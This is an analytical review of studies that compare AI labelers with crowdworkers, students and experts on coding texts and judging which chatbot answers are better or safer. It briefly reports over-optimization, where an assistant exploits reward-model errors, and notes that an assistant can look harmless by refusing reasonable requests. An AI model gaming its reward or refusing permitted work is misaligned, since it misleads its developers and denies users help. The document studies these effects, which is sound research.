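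| Compared with an expert | Texts on which models agree | Texts on which models split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Another expert | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| One of the three coders | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| A model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| A crowdworker | 68.3% | 65.8% |

On the first set of texts, experts, coders and models nearly always gave the same label, but crowdworkers gave a different one almost a third of the time. These texts were not hard for anyone who paid attention and understood the codebook, so the crowdworkers' disagreement looks more like inattention or confusion than a considered alternative reading.

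On the second set, the crowdworkers matched the experts more often than the models did, 65.8% against 56.4%, but the way the texts were selected nearly guarantees the models' low figure. If seven of thirteen models say yes to a text and six say no, the average model matches an expert's yes 54% of the time and an expert's no 46% of the time, whichever answer is right. The crowdworkers' figure isn't constrained in this way. There were also only ten such texts per task, and the experts disagreed with each other on 40% of the comparisons. The results are therefore weak evidence that crowdworkers are better on hard cases, though they do show that models, crowdworkers and experts all failed to apply these codebooks reliably to the disputed texts.

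The crowdworkers saw more disputed texts than a random sample would contain. In the two tasks with experts, nearly all of the models' advantage came from undisputed texts, so the gap in raw agreement between models and crowdworkers is probably larger in everyday use than the survey suggests.

These figures clearly favour the models, but they compare one model label with one worker's label, and anyone who buys crowd labels can pay several workers per text and take a vote. If each worker has a 68% chance of matching the expert on an undisputed text, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of eleven workers would match about 90% of the time, about as often as a single model. Real workers sometimes share a misreading, so the vote would probably do a bit worse. The models' main advantage over a large vote may be that they need only one label per text instead of eleven.

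### Coders who were also the authors

The three people whose labels served as the benchmark also wrote the paper, and they had a hypothesis about the outcome. They used GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, to help draft the codebooks from the published articles. The codebook template came from research on prompting language models, and the crowdworkers had to follow instructions built on it. Each of these choices could bias the comparison towards the models.

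Nakamura and colleagues checked the three coders against the original researchers' labels, which were available for three of the studies. The coders disagreed with those labels no more than with each other. Models from other developers also did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the results don't depend on that one model.

The most useful check covers both the coders and the codebooks. The researchers took three further datasets with coding instructions that other people had written, and compared the models with the original coders:

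- For a dataset with three categories and six original coders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had an alpha of about 0.44 with those coders, who averaged 0.45 with each other.
- For a set of sentences that might express nostalgia, with four original coders, GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 and the open-weight Gemma 3-27B scored 0.57, against 0.56 among the coders.
- For reports of political violence in Pakistan, sorted into 12 categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.64 and 0.67 against the original labels. The paper's own three coders averaged 0.46.

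This makes it unlikely that models match people only because the codebooks suit the models. But the researchers chose the stronger models for these comparisons, and weaker ones did not always do as well. The check also included no crowdworkers, so the evidence for a gap between models and crowdworkers still comes from codebooks in a format designed for models. Even so, when a task needs long instructions, crowdworkers' inability to follow them is a realistic problem.

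Better recruitment might have narrowed the gap, but the survey gives little indication of whom to recruit. Workers with more education or more interest in political news agreed with the coders slightly more often, but when the researchers compared only workers on the same task, they could no longer distinguish these differences from zero.

### When the codebook is at fault

Some disagreement comes from the rule rather than the labelers. The clearest case among the 14 tasks used records of American officials advising presidents during Cold War crises. The coders had to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was about 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. The three coders labeled the same 100 texts again, and their alpha rose to 0.64.

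Part of that rise may have come from the coders having already seen the texts and written the new rules themselves, which gave them a chance to agree on how to read them. The models had only the new wording to go on, so their results are better evidence that it helped. Several of the recent models rose to between 0.54 and 0.64 in agreement with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because they handled the longer instructions poorly.

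Crowdworkers who received the new codebook agreed with each other much more than those who received the old one (alpha of 0.36, compared with 0.05). Their agreement with the coders was only slightly higher (66%, compared with 60%), and that difference could be chance, with 10 workers in one group and 12 in the other.

Coders, models and crowdworkers each tended to split on the same texts. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, two randomly chosen models would disagree about 8% of the time on texts where the three coders were unanimous and 25% of the time where the coders were split. The pattern was weaker for crowdworkers across the 14 tasks. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts and codebooks is a shared source of disagreement, and that a researcher should not assume the model is wrong whenever it differs from a human coder.

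That conclusion seems right but incomplete, because shared difficulty doesn't always mean that a text is ambiguous. Some texts have a correct label that is hard to see, and careful people will disagree about those too. Measuring a model's agreement with people cannot distinguish these texts from ambiguous ones, or show that the model is more accurate than its human benchmark. That requires reference labels from a source other than a coder.

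### A reference that no coder made

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, collected Twitter messages that members of parliament in 11 countries had posted in the two months before an election. The labeler had to guess from a single message which of two major parties the politician belonged to. The politician's party is public record, so a model gets full credit for a right answer even if every human coder is wrong.

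For most countries he used 250 messages from each party, after removing replies, shared posts, messages with links and anything under 100 characters. Some messages were easy to classify, such as attacks on the other party's leader. Others required obscure knowledge, such as where the Swedish parties stand on the size of the wolf population. Many were nearly impossible to classify, such as birthday wishes to staff.

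Bermejo and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time in the American sample, while the best human result, a majority vote of political science experts, was 86.0%. The crowdworkers held MTurk's "Master" qualification, which only some workers have, and their combined vote did no better than the experts'. This result is stronger than a win over individual workers because voting had already removed some of the human noise.

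Törnberg compared GPT-4 with human coders only in the American case, although his abstract describes it as more accurate than human coders in all the countries. For the other countries, he compared it with two older kinds of text classifier. GPT-4 was less accurate outside the United States than in it.

Törnberg's study shows that a model can beat a panel of experts at reading political texts when the answers are checked against an independent fact, here the writer's party. It is less informative about whether a model follows rules better than experts do. Guessing a party from a message about a local airport rewards extensive knowledge of political trivia, which gives a language model an obvious advantage, and the model may even have seen some of the messages or read about their authors in training. A coder applying a codebook usually has to set aside what she knows and follow someone else's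 definition.

### Students and outsourced coders

If crowdworkers do badly because they know little about the subject or don't care about the result, then better-educated and better-motivated people should do as well as AI labelers. Two studies let us test this.

Bermejo and colleagues used 210 Spanish news articles about a government programme that paid off the debts of local councils. Labelers had to list and count the municipalities in each article, say whether it criticised the municipal government, and identify who was criticising whom. The last task is hard without local knowledge, because an article may name a councillor but not his party.

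The human labelers were 146 students at a Spanish business school who each read three articles for course credit. The researchers replaced anyone who failed an attention check or left the survey unfinished, so this was a more favourable group than an ordinary crowd. To produce the reference labels, one researcher labeled every article, a second person went through each article again, and other researchers settled the disagreements.

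All four models, the oldest being GPT-3.5, beat the students on all five tasks. They also beat the better half of the students, and did better on long and difficult articles than the students did on short and easy ones. The strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, processed the whole set twice for \$2.28.

In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, Hudde and Taflinger (2026) found a smaller gap between models and two Master's-level student assistants. The texts were 1,419 short survey answers from young Americans about whether they would date someone from the other party. Labelers had two pages of instructions and 15 codes, such as "unwilling because of different values" or "willing because politics is irrelevant". Hudde and Taflinger developed the scheme and agreed on the reference labels together.

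Accuracy here is Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The two students scored 0.65 and 0.66 against the reference. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.72 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.71, and GPT-5.2 also beat both students. But GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, the least advanced models from OpenAI and Mistral in the comparison, did considerably worse than the students. A researcher who picks a weak model to save money can therefore get worse labels than the students would have produced.

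Most models improved when Hudde and Taflinger put 200 labeled examples into the prompt. The students didn't get those examples, so the fair comparison is between the students and the models without them. Hudde and Taflinger also checked whether the differences in labeling would have changed a real finding. In the same survey, respondents had rated fictional dating profiles, and those who had written that they were unwilling to date across party lines reacted worst to profiles from the other party. The estimates were almost identical whether the labels came from the researchers, the students or any of the models. Better labeling therefore made little difference to that analysis, though the models were cheaper than people.

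People who try hard can still misunderstand a rule. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked students to mark the sentiment towards each aspect of a restaurant, such as food or service, that a sentence in a German review mentioned. Two of the students also marked every unmentioned aspect as neutral, which was a bias rather than noise. The researchers took a majority vote of three students, which removes the mistake when only one of the three makes it.

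Together, these results make it fairly safe to conclude that a capable current model gives better labels than a single lightly trained person when applying a written rule to a text. This holds for MTurk workers, workers on newer crowd platforms and university students, in English and Spanish, and with reference labels from assistants, researchers and public records. Each study has weaknesses, but they mostly differ from study to study.

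### When the crowdworker is the authority

The advantage shouldn't extend to labels that report something only the crowdworker knows, such as their own feelings. For the NewsEmp datasets, which are used in empathy research, crowdworkers read news stories about people or nature coming to harm, wrote short essays in response, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt six emotions, such as sympathy and tenderness. Each essay's label is the average of its writer's six ratings.

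Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, suspected that many of these ratings were careless. One participant wrote that her heart was breaking for the victims of a war but gave herself the lowest possible score. Another summarised a mining disaster in a flat, factual tone and gave themselves a 7. The researchers had a language model rate the essays on the same six emotions, and replaced a crowdworker's score whenever the two differed by more than a set threshold. They then trained a small model on the corrected data and tested how well its predictions correlated with other participants' self-ratings, which they left uncorrected.

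| Training labels | Correlation with held-out self-reports |
|---|---:|
| Crowdworkers' own scores | 0.536 |
| Scores replaced if they differ by more than 4 points | 0.589 |
| All scores replaced by the language model's | 0.483 |

Replacing only the most extreme mismatches improved the predictions at least slightly at every threshold from 3 to 5.5 points, but replacing every score made them worse than using the crowdworkers' scores alone. A plausible explanation is that the language model rates how much empathy an essay expresses, which is related to but different from how much the writer felt. A careless click is a likely cause of a five-point gap between the two scores, but when the gap is one point, the writer's own score is probably more accurate.

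The test set had only 83 essays, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the test labels were the crowdworkers' own, so the improvement could not have come just from favouring the language model's opinion. The result supports using a model to catch gross errors in self-reports, but not to replace the people reporting.

### Trained experts are a harder comparison

There is much less evidence that AI labelers beat trained experts. Nakamura and colleagues say their study does not compare models with a trained coding team. Their three coders had no practice round and no meeting to resolve disagreements, both standard in careful projects, so they probably agreed with each other less than a trained team would.

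In the Spanish study, the experts still did better than the models. On the three tasks where everyone had the same guidelines, the second expert's labels matched the first's on 82% to 91% of articles. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the final labels somewhat less often, but they reached at least the 70% that researchers commonly treat as acceptable, and the students did not. The experts' figure may be inflated, since the second expert received the first's labels. The models also date from 2024.

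Nakamura and colleagues also cite two recent studies in which models struggled. Halterman and Keith (2026) found that models can fail to follow political science codebooks when researchers define a complex concept in their own way, and Goodall and colleagues (2026) reported difficulties with ethnographic texts. The first problem may have eased with newer models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, which Halterman and Keith had adapted.

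Most of these designs could not have shown a model beating experts, because experts wrote the reference labels. The best a model could do was agree with the experts as well as they agreed with each other, and the strongest models roughly did so on the two datasets with several original coders. Törnberg's design could show a model beating experts, and GPT-4 did beat them, but the task involved guessing and favoured broad knowledge over following a codebook.

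A convincing test would have trained experts and models label the same randomly chosen texts, and would score both against reference labels that neither group had made. Until someone runs such a test across a range of codebooks, the claim that models apply written rules better than trained experts is unproven, and a model may not improve on a team that a researcher has already trained.

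## Do AI labelers beat crowdworkers at judging which answer is better or safer?

Törnberg could check every guess against a politician's party, but most preference labels can't be checked against a fact. For those, researchers can only score a labeler by how often it agrees with other people. If 60% of users prefer the sympathetic answer for the panicking presenter and 40% prefer the brisk one, no labeler can agree with more than 60% of users on that pair.

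A labeler's agreement rate is hard to interpret without measuring how often people agree with each other on the same pairs. If 60% of users prefer the more sympathetic of two answers, a labeler that always picks that answer agrees with a randomly chosen user 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen users agree with each other only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. The labeler scores eight points higher just by always siding with the majority. On a pair where 95% of users prefer the same answer, 60% agreement would be poor.

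### Leaving one person out

Researchers usually set that human baseline with a leave-one-out comparison. They collect labels from several people, then score both the model and one person against the other people's labels. They repeat this for each person.

Suppose two crowdworkers and a model pick the sympathetic answer, and a third crowdworker picks the brisk one. We can compare the model with each worker by counting how many of the other two workers each agrees with. The third worker agrees with neither of the others, while the model agrees with both. The first worker ties with the model because the other two workers are split, so each agrees with one. Repeating this over many pairs of answers shows whether the model or a typical worker is closer to the rest of the group. Each worker's own vote is left out because including it in the majority would inflate her agreement score.

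Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts to stand in for crowdworkers, so that researchers could try out training methods without paying people. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a crowdworker outside the vote agreed with it 66% of the time. A plain GPT-4 prompt did about as well as the pool, and the best single prompt reached 68%. The crowdworkers were better than a typical crowd, since the team had tested 34 people from MTurk and kept the 16 who agreed with them on more than 70% of the test questions.

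GPT-4's labels were much more consistent than the crowdworkers'. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for crowdworkers and 0.1 for GPT-4 with the plain prompt.

By a rough calculation that treats every pair as equally hard, a labeler that always picked the more popular answer would have matched a vote of three workers about 83% of the time, compared with GPT-4's 65%. One worker matched a vote of three others 66% of the time, which implies that each worker picks the more popular answer about 74% of the time and that the vote does so about 83% of the time. GPT-4's 65% match implies that it picked the more popular answer on only about 73% of pairs. Since GPT-4 rarely contradicted itself, it must have disagreed with the crowd on mostly the same pairs each time. This fits Lambert's description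 of AI labels as low-noise and high-bias, at least when the crowd's majority is the standard.

### Turning the comparison into a test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives developers a yes-or-no answer on whether to replace the workers, which a difference between 65% and 66% doesn't settle. The procedure needs only three annotators or more and about 50 to 100 items.

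For each item, the researcher sets aside person $j$ and calculates the share of the remaining people who gave the model's label and the share who gave $j$'s label. Across all the items that $j$ labeled, $\rho^f_j$ is the fraction on which the model's share is at least as high as $j$'s, and $\rho^h_j$ is the fraction on which $j$'s share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both. The model beats person $j$ if the data support the following inequality at the usual 5% significance level:

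$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the humans are crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the human annotators, after a correction for testing several of them at once.

Suppose that, over 100 pairs, the model is closer to the group than one crowdworker on 20, the crowdworker is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho^f_j$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h_j$ is 0.80. With the crowdworker margin of 0.1, the model clearly wins (p ≈ 0.006 before the correction). Without a margin, its lead could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). A pass therefore means that the model is not much worse than a typical annotator and may be better. The margin is widest for experts, so a pass against them allows the largest shortfall.

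Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a labeler that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score on the test, which therefore penalises a model for catching an error that most of the crowd missed.

The study tried six models, all from 2024 or earlier, on ten datasets. After several prompting methods were tried, at least one model passed the test on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, in which people compare two chatbot conversations. It is the closest of the ten to ordinary preference labeling. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 68% of those comparisons, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 66%, but GPT-4o still did not meet the test's standard for beating an individual annotator.

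This failure is weak evidence against the models. The dataset had 120 comparisons with about two labels each, so setting one annotator aside usually left only one other person to compare with. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because it becomes uncertain whether the model or the excluded annotator is closer to the group. The MT-Bench annotators were also experts, so the result is little evidence about whether GPT-4o could replace crowdworkers.

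Results on another dataset varied with what the labeler had to judge. Experts had rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers on ten aspects. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects, including how well the answer dealt with mental health. GPT-4o still passed overall, so a single verdict on "better" can hide differences between aspects.

### Testing newer models on sparse labels

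The original test works only if the same people label all the items. Preference datasets rarely meet this condition, because a large pool of workers each contribute a few judgments. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, therefore developed a version that ignores who gave each label:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
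3. Replace one label on each item with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if alpha stays within a margin of its original value in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or $0.1 \times (1 - \alpha)$, so it is wider on tasks where people agree less. In simulations with 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed the test, compared with less than 5% of the less accurate models.

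Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that asks for reasoning first, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Gemini-3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one kind of prompt, compared with 8 of 17 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows alpha with the standard prompt on four text datasets that involve quality or safety.

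| What people judged | Three people | One replaced by Gemini-3.1 Pro | One replaced by GPT-5.6 Terra | One replaced by Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Which answer is better (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Quality of a summary (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Safety of a chatbot's answers (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Persuasiveness (Persuasion) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

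These figures understate the differences between models and people, because one of the three pairs in a panel of one model and two people is still two humans. If the model uses the categories about as often as people do, an alpha of 0.33 on MultiPref implies roughly 0.36 between Gemini and a person, against 0.28 between two people. By the same arithmetic, the alpha between GPT-5.6 Terra and a person would be about 0.22. On persuasiveness, Gemini's agreement with people would be slightly worse than chance.

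The MultiPref result is good evidence that a current model can agree with people about which answer is better more than people agree with each other. But this depends on the model, and choosing GPT-5.6 Terra would have lowered agreement.

A model can also pass even if agreement falls noticeably. On MultiPref, the margin is about 0.07, so the panel's alpha could fall from 0.28 to nearly 0.21, which would mean an alpha of only about 0.17 between the model and a person. Most models that passed did better than this, and the panel's alpha rose after the swap in 49 of the 71 passing cases.

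Passing the test means very little when people hardly agree. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random labels starts to pass when human alpha falls below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including images, video and speech, were below that level.

### Safety ratings

The safety dataset in the table contains 350 conversations in which people discussed sensitive topics with a chatbot. Over a hundred crowdworkers rated each conversation, which is unusually many, so the average rating is a good measure of what this group of workers thinks. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, randomly split 112 of the workers into two halves and found that the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95. So when a model disagrees with the overall average, noise in the human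 ratings is not a plausible explanation.

Movva and colleagues had five models rate the same conversations as crowdworkers and compared each model with individual workers. The median worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the average rating. GPT-4 reached 0.59, higher than 81% of the workers, when it analysed the conversation before rating it safe or unsafe, but only 0.47 without the analysis. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.58 when it gave only a rating. The other three models were between 0.44 and 0.51 with either prompt. Whether a model beat the median worker therefore depended on both the model and the prompt.

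Movva and colleagues also report that the average of three randomly chosen workers had a correlation of 0.72 with the full group, well above GPT-4. A standard formula for averaging independent ratings, where $r_1$ is one worker's correlation with the group, gives the correlation for $n$ workers:

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{n\, r_1^2}{1 + (n-1)\, r_1^2}}$$

With $r_1 = 0.51$, the formula gives 0.72 for three workers, which matches the reported figure, and 0.64 for two. On this task, GPT-4 therefore matched the group's view about as well as one and a half crowdworkers would. A developer already paying for two ratings per conversation would have got closer to that view by keeping both workers than by switching to GPT-4.

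When GPT-4 and the workers disagreed, GPT-4 tended to be more lenient about advice and stricter about prejudice. It called 27 conversations safe that most workers called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot gave a harmless reply, such as recommending honest communication in a relationship. GPT-4 also called 21 conversations unsafe that most workers called safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot made a biased remark, such as a positive stereotype, or replied neutrally to a hateful message.

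It isn't clear whether GPT-4 or the crowd was right when they disagreed. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo and colleagues, who collected the ratings, found that the crowd's majority differed from trust and safety experts on 34% of the conversations. GPT-4 may have agreed with the experts in some of the cases where it disagreed with the crowd, but Movva and colleagues did not check this.

Differences in measurement may partly explain why the newer models in Omar and colleagues' table seem to do worse than GPT-4 did in Movva and colleagues' study of the same dataset. Movva and colleagues used correlation, which is largely unaffected by how strict a labeler is overall, as long as it ranks conversations in a similar order. Omar and colleagues used alpha, which falls if the model calls many more conversations unsafe than people do. Movva and colleagues also tuned their prompt on a related set of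 conversations. When Omar and colleagues let each model use its best prompt, Gemini-3.1 Pro, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of GPT-5.6 all passed.

These passes are for agreement with the whole pool of workers. Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx workers. Movva and colleagues had found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 matched different groups, but they warned that their samples were too small to rule one out. They also asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe, and it did no better than chance.

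In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI labelers agreed with human raters on 62% to 71% of safety judgments overall. Every model was below 60% on self-harm, while the best one reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. Crowdworkers in Safe RLHF agreed with each other on 66.53% of safety comparisons, near the middle of the overall range. The two studies used different conversations and raters, so this is only weak evidence that the models were about as good as another human rater.

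### Assistants trained on each kind of label

Developers use preference labels to train assistants, so agreement with people only indirectly measures how useful the labels are. A more direct test is to train one assistant on human labels and another on AI labels, then have human judges compare their answers. A model is less suitable as a judge because it may favor an assistant trained on a similar model's preferences.

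Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model in the 2022 paper introducing Constitutional AI was trained on a mixture of human and AI labels, and that the researchers did not compare the two. Lee and colleagues made that comparison on three tasks, and Dubois and colleagues made it on a fourth. Humans judged all of the results below.

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels | No preference training |
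|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries: wins over the untrained assistant (Lee) | 73% | 71% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the untrained assistant (Lee) | 64% | 63% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless (Lee) | 76% | 88% | 64% |
| General instructions: wins over an older OpenAI model (Dubois) | 55% | 50% | 44% |

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between assistants trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels, for either summaries or helpful dialogue. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the assistant trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. The AI labels came from PaLM 2, a fairly old Google model released in 2023.

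Assistants trained on AI labels gave harmless answers clearly more often than those trained on human labels. This may be because the human labels for this task came from HH-RLHF, where workers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. But the evaluators rated only whether each answer was harmless, and an assistant can score well on that by refusing many reasonable requests. The ratings therefore don't show how AI labels affected helpfulness.

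In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained on human labels scored five points higher than the one trained on AI labels from the plain GPT-4 prompt. This advantage is less convincing than it looks. With 805 test instructions, the gap is only about twice its standard error. The workers who judged the answers also came from the same pool as those who labeled the training data, so the assistant trained on human labels had already learned its judges' preferences.

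The crowdworkers gave the small assistant trained on their labels a higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), which surprised Dubois and colleagues. They suspect this happened because they had asked ChatGPT for short answers and the workers liked long ones. The simulated judges put ChatGPT well ahead of the equivalent assistant trained on simulated labels. They also gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79%, compared with 70% from the workers. Switching from human to AI judges can therefore change a result more than switching from human to AI training labels.

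### What steady labels do during training

AlpacaFarm also tested whether the consistency of AI labels helps in training. A reward model only approximates what people want. As an assistant trains for longer, its scores keep rising, and at first people like its answers more too. Eventually the assistant finds answers that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them, and people like its answers less. Researchers call this over-optimization.

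Dubois and colleagues trained assistants with several methods and plotted their win rates against the reward model's scores. When crowdworkers did the labeling and judging, win rates rose and then fell as the scores increased. The same happened with the 13 simulated annotators after the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. With the single GPT-4 prompt as both labeler and judge, win rates did not fall.

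They suspect that inconsistent labels damage the reward model and leave more mistakes for the assistant to exploit. Random flips alone seemed enough to cause the decline, although the effect was strongest with both flips and a varied pool. This harm can go unnoticed when the reward model still ranks most answers correctly, as Wu's did, because heavy training moves the assistant beyond those answers.

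However, the GPT-4 result looks better than it should because GPT-4 also judged the answers. The absence of a decline shows only that the reward model stayed close to GPT-4's preferences. If GPT-4 consistently gave high ratings to something that people disliked, the assistant could get steadily worse for people while its win rate kept rising. Dubois and colleagues warn that a developer relying on these results would wrongly conclude that it was safe to train for much longer.

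Human judges preferred the assistant trained on consistent GPT-4 labels in 50% of its comparisons. The assistant trained on varied and randomly flipped labels won only 43%, about the same as with no preference training. Consistency therefore helped among AI labels. But crowdworkers' labels produced a win rate of 55% despite being far less consistent than GPT-4's, because they at least roughly matched what the human judges liked.

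An AI labeler's agreement with people on individual pairs can also be a poor guide to the quality of the assistant it helps train. When Lee and colleagues replaced their large labeler with one the same size as the assistant, agreement with human labels on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the assistant's win rate over the untrained version did not fall significantly (71% to 68%). If many of the smaller labeler's extra mistakes were random, the reward model could average them out. In another comparison of two assistants, the one trained on AI labels that better matched people's judgments did significantly better, though Lee and colleagues caution that two assistants are too few to establish a rule.

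### Combining human and AI labels

If people's errors are mostly noise and a model's are mostly bias, combining their labels might work better than using either kind alone. Lee and colleagues trained on both kinds together and saw no improvement over human labels alone, but they thought other ways of combining the labels might still work.

One alternative is to route each pair to the labeler more likely to get it right, an idea that Miranda and colleagues, who released MultiPref, explored in 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used people in a related way. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and had human annotators label a small part of them carefully. They then repeated three steps eight times:

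1. Train a reward model on the AI labels and test it on the human ones.
2. Search the unchecked data for pairs similar to those that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have a group of language models label these pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The number of similar pairs that the search returns in the second step depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the human chose. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the reward model has got the pair wrong, and the search returns eight similar pairs. If $p$ is above 0.5, it returns $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four when $p$ is 0.6 and one when $p$ is 0.9. Through this search, human judgments on a few difficult cases affect the labels on many others.

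People stopped labeling after about a million pairs. Liu and colleagues then used the reward model from the first stage and a second one trained only on human-checked labels to select which of the remaining pairs to relabel with language models. They ended up with 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them.

They tested these reward models on benchmarks, which are sets of answer pairs where the preferred answer is already known. On a benchmark built from real human preferences, their 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 picked the preferred answer 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models in their comparison. On a companion benchmark where one answer is objectively correct, it scored 75.1%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4o and 64.4% for the best earlier open reward model. Its lead over the earlier reward models was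 larger on this second benchmark.

The mixture of labels may not explain all of the improvement, since the new reward models also used far more data and, in this case, a newer base model. Liu and colleagues say that further experiments confirmed the value of the human labels, the human examples in the prompts, and their strict labeling rules.

Liu and colleagues' annotators had much more help than a crowdworker who just reads two answers and picks one. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run code to check that it worked. They could also consult other AI systems, as long as they made the final decision themselves. Because these human labels came from people using search and AI assistance, their success gives little reason to think that ordinary crowd labels would add much to those of a good AI labeler.

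## How can a model trained on human judgments be more accurate than the people it learned from?

A group can be more accurate than any of its members. If five labelers each pick the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time:

$$10\,(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5\,(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

A majority vote of eleven such labelers would be right 92% of the time, even though no individual has become more accurate. They make mistakes on different pairs, so those who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

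A model trained on everyone's labels can get a similar benefit even if each pair has only one label. Suppose that in each of a thousand pairs, one answer is accurate and the other contains a recognisable error, and that 70% of the labels favour the accurate answer. A reward model that can detect the error minimises its loss by giving the accurate answer a probability of about 0.7 in every pair. It therefore ranks all thousand pairs correctly, although 300 of its training labels were wrong.

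The effect disappears if the model trains for so long that it memorises the 300 wrong labels, or if the mistakes follow a pattern that it can learn. Suppose the labelers are still right 70% of the time overall, but each is right only 30% of the time on the fifth of pairs where a long answer hides an error, and 80% of the time on the rest. A vote of five now gets 79% of all pairs right instead of 84%. On the difficult pairs the vote is right only 16% of the time, less often than a single labeler, and adding voters makes it worse. A reward model trained on these labels can also learn to prefer the long answer in such pairs.

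Most AI labelers were never trained on crowdworkers' labels for the task they are given. They learned from text by a huge number of people, and later from preference labels on other tasks. So it isn't obvious that they behave like an average of many people, and this needs testing.

### Estimating what a group thinks

The most direct test uses an average as the reference label. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies perspective-taking, in which a labeler estimates how a named group would judge an item instead of giving their own judgment. A typical question is what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. The usual alternative is to ask some women and average their answers.

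Both methods estimate the same number, so one formula covers both. If someone averages $k$ estimates from one kind of source, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}_k = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,V}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias, $V$ is the variance of a single estimate, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the errors of two estimates after subtracting their shared bias. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows, so averaging more estimates cannot bring the total below the sum of the first two terms.

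Suppose 80% of a group finds a comment toxic. Each member's label is either 1 or 0, so the label of one randomly chosen member is an unbiased estimate of that share, with a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Suppose also that a model's estimates of the share have a bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.01.

| Estimate of the group's 80% | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|
| One direct label | 0.160 |
| Average of four direct labels | 0.040 |
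| One model estimate | 0.0325 |
| Average of five direct labels | 0.032 |
| Average of any number of model estimates | above 0.0225 |
| Average of eight direct labels | 0.020 |

The model beats four people, and the fifth person tips the balance. Eight people beat the model however many times it runs.

The 0.16 error can arise even if every member reports their own view perfectly, because one person's view is a poor guide to a divided group. If 98% of the group found the comment toxic, a single direct label would have an error of about 0.02 and would be more accurate than the model. So a steady, somewhat biased estimate has the largest advantage where people disagree most.

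Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments in their experiment. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment according to their own opinion, and the share of each group who found it toxic served as the reference. Other people and several language models then estimated those shares without seeing any of the ratings.

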